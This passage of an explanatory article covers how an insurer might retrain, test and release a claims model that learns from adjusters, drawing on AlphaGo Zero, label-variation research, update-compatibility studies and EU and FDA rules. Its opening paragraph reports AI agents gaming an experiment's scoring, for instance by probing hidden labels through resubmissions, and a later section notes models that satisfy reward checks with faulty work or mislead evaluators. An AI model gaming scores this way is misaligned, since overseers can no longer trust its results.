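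The agents had also exploited the scoring. On the maths task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the weak supervisor. Others ran the computer programs they were supposed to judge. Some changed a single answer, resubmitted the whole set and worked out the correct label from the change in the score. The researchers found and disqualified these entries. All this progress, legitimate or not, depended on a hidden set of correct answers. An insurer without such a set could use the published methods but could not calculate the PGR on its own claims.

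### Replacing human examples with answers a program can check

In some tasks, a program can tell whether an answer is right, and developers can then do without human examples. The best-known case is the board game Go. The AI company DeepMind had built AlphaGo, which first learned to predict expert players' moves and then improved by playing. In 2016 it defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned from *self-play*, meaning games against itself:

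1. A neural network with random settings looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations before each move. Its choice is usually better than the network's own first guess.
3. The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search program's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results.
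5. The improved network guides the next games, which makes the search stronger again.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

The team also trained an identical network to copy human moves. Of the three networks compared here, it agreed most often with professional players but was the weakest, so choosing by agreement would have selected the wrong one. It correctly predicted 54.3 percent of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0 percent for the self-play network after three days, but the self-play network was already beating it within the first 24 hours of training. A larger self-play network, trained for 40 days, still predicted only 51.3 percent. That network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program with the same basic design that had also used human data.

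Part of that disagreement reflected new knowledge. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to choose previously unknown variations over them.

Go is unusually suitable for this because its rules define every legal move and determine the winner, and a computer can play millions of games without harming anyone. No rule can determine whether a customer lied in a real insurance claim. An insurer could make one program invent fraudulent claims and another detect them, but the detector would learn to catch the kinds of fraud the first program invents.

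Developers train language models on problems with checkable answers where they can. For a maths problem with a known solution, the model writes several attempts, a program compares each final answer with the solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For code, the program can run tests instead. Nobody has to demonstrate the method, so the model can find one that its developers would not have thought of. But a model trained on this kind of *checkable reward* learns whatever satisfies the check, which can include faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer or code whose main flaw the tests miss.

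Most tasks have no such check, as Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge. To train a helpful assistant, developers usually ask people which of two replies they prefer, train a *reward model* to predict those choices, then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model also copies human decisions, and it can learn the evaluators' mistakes. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which language models led people with limited time or skill to overrate the models' answers or programs.

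The insurer can still use answers that a program can check, such as whether a repair bill adds up, whether the policy was in force on the date of the accident, and whether another customer has submitted the same photograph. If adjusters and the program disagree about a sum, there is no reason to train on the adjusters' answer. To determine whether a customer lied, the insurer has to rely on measured outcomes, which have gaps, or on careful human investigation.

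### Whether people should remain the standard

The right answer to a question about what people want or will accept depends partly on human judgement. Such questions include whether a joke is too cruel for a children's forum, how sharply a taxi should brake, and how many honest customers an insurer may annoy to catch a dishonest one. A model can't be more right than everyone affected about what they would accept, but it may predict their answer better than any one of them.

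Wen, Ankner and colleagues demonstrated the difference with an invented preference, counting whichever poem in a pair mentioned the sun as better. Their method without human labels did no better than guessing. It could draw out what a model knew about arithmetic, but the model could not have learned in pretraining that these particular people liked poems about the sun. An insurer's tolerance for delay is similar, because someone at the company has to choose it.

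Treating disagreement between labellers as noise to be cancelled out can do harm. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects that this usual practice assumes every case has a single true answer. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), people disagree for many reasons, and models that take account of disagreement can be more accurate, be better calibrated and reveal minority views.

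Suppose three of ten moderators find a post insulting, and all three belong to the group it mocks. Under a majority vote, the label is "not insulting" and their answers count as mistakes. A platform that wants to know how that group will react should give those three answers more weight, or at least use "30 percent" as the training label instead of "not insulting". If it asks the same moderators again a month later and they give the same answers, they probably hold a stable opinion and did not click the wrong button. Models may not reflect such divisions, since many of the methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* gave overconfident answers to questions of value.

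When the question is a matter of fact, such as whether an invoice is forged, people's answers are only evidence. Suppose a well-calibrated model puts the chance of forgery at 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1. An adjuster who is right 85 percent of the time, with independent errors, says the invoice is genuine. Her answer divides the odds by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, which leaves 3.4 to 1, a 77 percent chance of forgery. If a second, equally accurate adjuster independently agrees with her, the chance falls to 37 percent. The insurer can train on this combined probability instead of the model's answer or the adjusters', provided it knows how accurate each of them is.

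An insurer that knows its adjusters miss inflated bills has no good reason to teach a model to miss them. Silver and colleagues warned that expert data may limit how well a system can perform, and their own results in Go support this. The argument for keeping people as the standard, even on factual questions, is that a company can ask an adjuster for her reasons and compare them with the documents, whereas a model trained without human labels may have learned to answer a different question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept that people still have to write the principles an assistant should follow and check that it interprets them as intended. Human reasons are a good way to check a model, but the adjusters' decisions can still be wrong.

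Most decisions involve both kinds of question. To decide which claims to investigate, the insurer can train a model on the best available evidence to estimate the chance of fraud, and ask managers or customers how much trouble to honest customers is acceptable. Adjusters' decisions reflect answers to both questions, but adjusters may be the wrong people to answer the second.

If the insurer does want human judgement as its target, it can have the model predict what adjusters would conclude after long thought instead of copying their quick decisions. On Arbital, Paul Christiano suggests that a machine might do this better than a person who decides in a hurry or under emotional pressure, and proposes a test. The insurer would record everything known about a set of claims at the time, along with the adjusters' quick decisions and the model's predictions. Other adjusters would then discuss each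 claim at length without having seen either. The insurer would count how often the quick decisions matched their conclusions and how often the predictions did.

Suppose the model's predictions match the considered decision on 180 of 200 claims, and the adjusters' quick decisions match it on 170. If the model alone was right on 25 claims and the quick decision alone on 15, the difference could easily be chance, but the same proportions in 1,000 claims would be convincing. The model would then represent the adjusters' considered views better than their everyday decisions do, and Christiano thinks this would substantially weaken the objection to letting it decide.

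## Testing a retrained model and putting it into service

Whichever labels the insurer trains on, it then has to decide whether to replace the old model with the new one. Developers usually test a new model on recent cases kept out of training. For a model that copies human decisions, this test tends to favour the candidate that most resembles the model already in service.

### Why recent labels favour the old model

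In the experiment with hidden advice, adjusters agreed with the insurer's model on 80 percent of claims when they didn't see its advice and on 92 percent when they did. Suppose the insurer now tests two candidates, an exact copy of the old model and a model that always makes the decision adjusters would make without advice.

| Labels used for the test | Score of the exact copy | Score of the model that decides as adjusters would |
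|---|---|---|
| Unassisted decisions | 80% | 100% |
| Assisted decisions | 92% | 88% |
| Nine machine-made labels for every assisted decision | 99.2% | 80.8% |

The copy scores higher on assisted decisions because the old model's advice changed the adjusters' decisions on 12 of every 100 claims, and the better candidate loses a point for each of those claims.

The insurer should therefore test on unassisted decisions. It can set aside a random quarter of each month's unassisted sample for testing and never train on it. But this test shows only whether the model follows current practice, and agreement with adjusters is a poor measure of a model that may be better than they are. To learn whether the model's decisions are right, the insurer needs a reference set.

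### Building a reference set

Kagiyama, Tokodi and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "reference standard" to "ground truth" in *PRIME 2.0*, their checklist for research on AI and heart imaging, because the people who label images are never completely certain. They ask researchers to record where the labels came from, how many people made them, what qualifications those people had, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements.

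The insurer could build its set like this:

1. Draw 1,000 recent claims at random from all claims, including those that the model paid automatically.
2. Restore each file to its state at the time of the decision, without the model's output, the original decision or anything that happened later.
3. Have two adjusters decide each claim separately under the current written rules.
4. Send every disagreement to a senior investigator, along with a random tenth of the claims on which the two adjusters agreed.
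5. Fully investigate a random 100 of the claims, and store what the investigators find next to the panel's answer.

At the prices used earlier, steps 3 and 4 cost about $40,000. If each adjuster is right 85 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the investigator should find about two mistakes among the 75 agreements. Ten mistakes would suggest that the adjusters tend to make the same mistakes.

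The investigations in step 5 can reveal frauds that the whole panel missed. But a proven fraud doesn't necessarily make "pay at once" the wrong answer, because the file may have contained no sign of it. The insurer should therefore keep the panel's answers separate from the investigations' findings.

Even with this procedure, about 3.5 percent of the panel's answers would be wrong, so a perfect model would score 96.5 percent. If the panel's errors are unrelated to the models' errors, a model that is truly 3 points more accurate than another would appear only 2.8 points more accurate.

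A rule change makes some answers in the reference set out of date. The new rule changed the right decision for 20 percent of water damage claims, or 2 percent of all claims. On the old set, a model that has learned the rule would score 2 points lower than an otherwise identical model that hasn't, when it should score 2 points higher. Adjusters therefore have to decide the affected claims again before the next test. The insurer can also replace a quarter of the set every three months to include new kinds of claim, and use the retired claims for training.

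Until then, the reference claims and any others from the same accident or customer must stay out of the training data. Repeated testing also makes the set less reliable. If the insurer tries 20 equally good models on the same 1,000 claims and keeps the one with the highest score, that model could look almost two points better than it is. It's safer to choose between models on other data and use the reference set only to test the chosen one.

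### Comparing the models claim by claim

The first step towards release is to run the old and new models on the same reference claims and count four kinds of result:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 865 | 35 |
| **Old model wrong** | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy rises from 90 to 92.5 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points. The new model fixes 60 of the old model's errors but makes 35 new ones. In *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) call such new errors *negative flips* and argue that one can do more harm than a fix does good. For example, better results for other people do little for someone who searches their photos for a dog and no longer finds the right picture.

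If a new error costs the insurer twice as much as a fix saves, the 35 new errors outweigh the 60 fixes. The break-even ratio is 60 / 35, or about 1.7.

Träuble and colleagues also propose a rule for individual cases. A company that stores its models' answers should replace an old answer only if

probability that the new answer is right / probability that the old answer is right > cost of a new error / value of a fix

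With two possible answers and a cost ratio of 2, the new answer must be more than 67 percent likely to be right. In tests on three sets of images, the method introduced far fewer negative flips than the alternatives, and its accuracy was competitive. But it assumes that the models' errors are independent, which would be a poor assumption for an insurer whose new model learned partly from the old one's output.

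Next, someone should read all 35 claims that the new model got wrong and the old one got right. Some will be borderline, and in a few the reference answer may be wrong. If 20 of the 35 concern storm damage, the insurer has probably found a fault in the training data. The insurer should also count needless investigations and mistaken payments separately, since overall accuracy and the AUC can both hide an increase in one kind of error.

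### When a more accurate model makes people less accurate

People who work with a model learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. The final decisions can then get worse even though the model has improved. Suppose an adjuster knows that the old model is bad at storm damage. It makes 100 errors in 1,000 claims, 80 of them on storms, and she catches all 80, so 20 errors remain. The new model makes only 60 errors, but they are all on burglaries, where she has learned to trust it. If she keeps checking only the storm claims, all 60 errors remain.

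*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes 2019 findings by Bansal and colleagues that updating a system disrupted people's understanding of it and sharply reduced the accuracy of people and machine together. Accuracy recovered as people learned how the new version behaved, but in a hospital, patients could be harmed during the weeks of adjustment.

A system may also give a doctor different diagnoses for two patients with the same symptoms, one seen before an update and one after, and the newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better. Hatherley calls it *update opacity* when users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system. Possible remedies include regular reports on what has changed and updates designed to preserve earlier correct answers, but each has limits or risks.

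The insurer can at least give adjusters a page of examples from the comparison, showing which kinds of claim the new model handles better and which it handles worse. It should also mark the assisted decisions from the first few weeks after an update, because adjusters may then trust the model on the wrong claims.

### Patients who lose their place on the list

An update can also move some people far down a ranking. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied models that predict which emergency patients will need admission to hospital. They simulated an update that added laboratory results, which only some patients had three hours after arrival. For comparison, they retrained the old model without any new kind of data.

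Each model put the 20 percent of visits with the highest predicted risk on an alert list. The researchers then counted how many of the patients whom the hospital later admitted were on that list:

| Model | Hospital 1, patients without lab results | Hospital 1, all patients | Hospital 2, patients without lab results | Hospital 2, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the old kinds of data | 18.8% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 37.8% |
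| Updated with lab results | 4.2% | 38.4% | 4.9% | 40.6% |
| Updated, with a separate threshold for patients without results | 18.7% | 38.1% | 22.4% | 40.1% |

The updated model caught more patients overall but missed nearly all of those without lab results. At the first hospital, it missed them mainly because it had learned that untested patients are usually at lower risk. That is true on average, and its predicted probabilities for these patients became more accurate. But it was no better at telling which of them were seriously ill, and an early alert may matter most for a patient nobody has examined closely yet.

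Siddappa and colleagues also looked at pairs of patients without lab results, only one of whom was later admitted. Where the old model had correctly ranked the admitted patient as higher risk, ordinary retraining reversed the order in 4.0 percent of pairs and the update in 5.7 percent. Where the old model had the order wrong, retraining corrected 11.1 percent of pairs and the update 14.2 percent. Both figures are needed because an exact copy of the old model would score zero on each. With a model based on decision trees instead, most of the extra reordering disappeared, but untested patients still dropped off the list.

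Training the update to preserve the old model's correct orderings helped only partly, catching 11.3 percent of the untested patients at the first hospital. Separate thresholds worked much better because they gave untested patients the same share of alerts as before. Even so, the updated model caught 11.7 percent of Black patients without lab results at that hospital, compared with 14.2 percent after ordinary retraining.

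These were simulations on past records, so they don't show what doctors would have done with the lists. Still, the insurer could easily make the same mistake. If it adds a program that analyses photographs, claims without photographs may almost vanish from the investigation list. The insurer should compare the old and new models separately on claims with photographs and claims without them.

### Running the new model unseen

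After these comparisons, the insurer can run a silent trial. For a month, the old model stays in service while the new model also processes every incoming claim, and the software stores the new model's output without showing it to anyone.

A silent trial is good at finding practical faults, such as photographs that arrive after the model has run or a database field that another department has renamed. It also shows how much work the new model would create. If the model would mark 2,600 claims a month for investigation instead of 2,000, the insurer needs more investigators or a different threshold.

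But a silent trial can't reveal a feedback loop, because people can't react to output they don't see. In the hospital simulations, for example, the false positive rate rose only after retraining on records that the false alarms had altered. To compare the two models during the month, the insurer should again use only unassisted decisions.

### Releasing it to a random part of the claims

The insurer can then let the new model handle a random 10 percent of claims, and later 50 percent, before replacing the old model. If the models make decisions automatically, the software can assign customers to one of them at random. If they advise adjusters, it's better to assign each adjuster or team to a single model, because someone who sees advice from both can't learn the tendencies of either.

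Medical researchers face the same choice. Kagiyama and colleagues note that researchers can randomise whole facilities, or introduce a system to all of them in stages, to reduce mixing between the groups. They warn that doctors who work first with a system and then without it may carry over what they learned.

Assigning each adjuster to a single model makes the comparison less precise. If four of the insurer's forty adjusters use the new model, and adjusters' agreement rates typically differ from the average by 5 points, the choice of those four alone creates a margin of error of about 5 points. Measuring how much each adjuster's rate changes from the month before should narrow that margin.

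During this stage, the insurer can measure for the first time how strongly people follow the new model. It should keep hiding the advice on some claims in both groups. If the old model's advice changed 60 percent of would-be disagreements and the new model's changes 75 percent, the human share of the assisted labels falls from 0.4 to 0.25. A small bias in every round of retraining could then build up to 4 times its size instead of 2.5 times. The new model might therefore need more unassisted labels to stay accurate, even if it is more accurate than the old one.

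A short release shows only people's first reactions, however. The effects of later retraining will take months to appear.

### When to go back to the old model

The insurer should decide before the release which results would make it *roll back*, or return to the old model. Otherwise, people who have spent months on the new model may find reasons to explain a bad result away. Once the new model has handled 1,000 claims and the old one 9,000, the limits might be:

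| Measure | Expected | Roll back if |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the new model marks "investigate" | 20%, from the silent trial | Below 15.6% or above 24.4% |
| Advice that adjusters overrule | 8%, as with the old model | Above 11% |
| Wrong decisions by the model in a random 200 claims, checked by senior investigators | 15, from the reference set | 28 or more |

These limits are wide because the insurer will check them often. If it checks five measures every week for eight weeks, it makes 40 checks. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 87 percent. Wider limits that cut the chance to 1 in 1,000 per check reduce that probability to 4 percent.

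If adjusters start overriding the model less often, the cause should be investigated. The new model may be making fewer mistakes, or adjusters may be trusting it too much, so the fall shouldn't trigger an automatic rollback.

Zhu (2026) argues in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* that, for software that outlines structures in medical scans, being able to reverse an update matters more than making it quickly. A single correction from a doctor may be wrong and affect more than the area it was meant to fix. To be able to roll back an update, the insurer has to keep the old model, its threshold, the code that prepares its data and the screen that displays its advice. It should practise switching back before the release.

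If the insurer goes back to the old model, someone still has to review the claims the new one wrongly paid. The labels the new model influenced also remain in the database, but the version number on each label lets the insurer leave them out of the next training set. Proof of fraud can take months to arrive, so the insurer should keep the old model ready long after the new one has taken over.

### What the law requires

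Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Developers must prevent a system's possibly biased output from affecting its later input, or keep that risk as low as they can. They must also take suitable measures against any such loops.

This passage doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to delay the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as judging whether someone is creditworthy, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. It gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay, and only one of the standards had been published by then.

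A high-risk system already in service before the relevant date falls under these requirements only if its design later changes significantly. However, a system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed significantly.

The passage may not cover every copying model. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An insurer whose staff retrain, test and install a new version each month might argue that its system doesn't adapt automatically, although the feedback loop would be the same. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not handling property claims, so the hypothetical insurer's system may not count as high-risk.

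Planning updates in advance can spare a provider a new official assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system that has already passed its assessment needs another after a substantial modification. But under *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider planned them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

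The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a similar arrangement. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get future updates approved along with the device. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time.

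In an earlier version of the guidance, published in December 2024, the FDA asked manufacturers to set the acceptance criteria for each change in advance. A retrained model that fails them is outside the plan, and departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device unlawful to sell. The FDA also recommended telling users that updates may change how the device performs and what the changes are, for example through a version history. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has since posted its own guidance on such plans for software, according to *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a blog post by the insurer Medmarc.

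### A checklist for the claims model

| Stage | What the insurer checks | It continues if |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Who decided each claim, and what that person had seen | Every new label carries the mark "unassisted", "assisted" or "machine-made" |
| Labels | Why decisions have changed since the last retraining | Claims with hidden advice point to a cause, and the training data suit it |
| Labels | The human share for each kind of claim | No kind of claim depends on machine-made labels alone |
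| Reference set | Whether the answers fit the current rules | Adjusters have decided the affected claims again |
| Reference set | Whether any of its claims are in the training data | None are, including related claims |
| Comparison | Errors fixed and new errors made | The fixes are worth more than the new errors cost, by more than the margin of error |
| Comparison | Every claim that only the old model got right | Someone has read them all and found no serious pattern |
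| Comparison | Needless investigations and mistaken payments, by kind of claim | Neither has risen beyond its limit, including on claims that lack any newly added data |
| Silent trial | Missing data, technical faults and workload | The model runs for a month without serious faults, and investigators can handle its output |
| Preparation | Rollback limits and the person who can order a rollback | Both are in writing, and staff have practised the switch |
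| Preparation | What adjusters know about the update | They have seen examples of what has changed |
| First 10 percent | The measures with fixed limits | All stay within their limits for a month |
| First 10 percent | How strongly adjusters follow the new advice | The insurer collects enough unassisted labels for the new human share |
| Full release | The unassisted sample and random investigations | Both continue every month, and the old model remains available |
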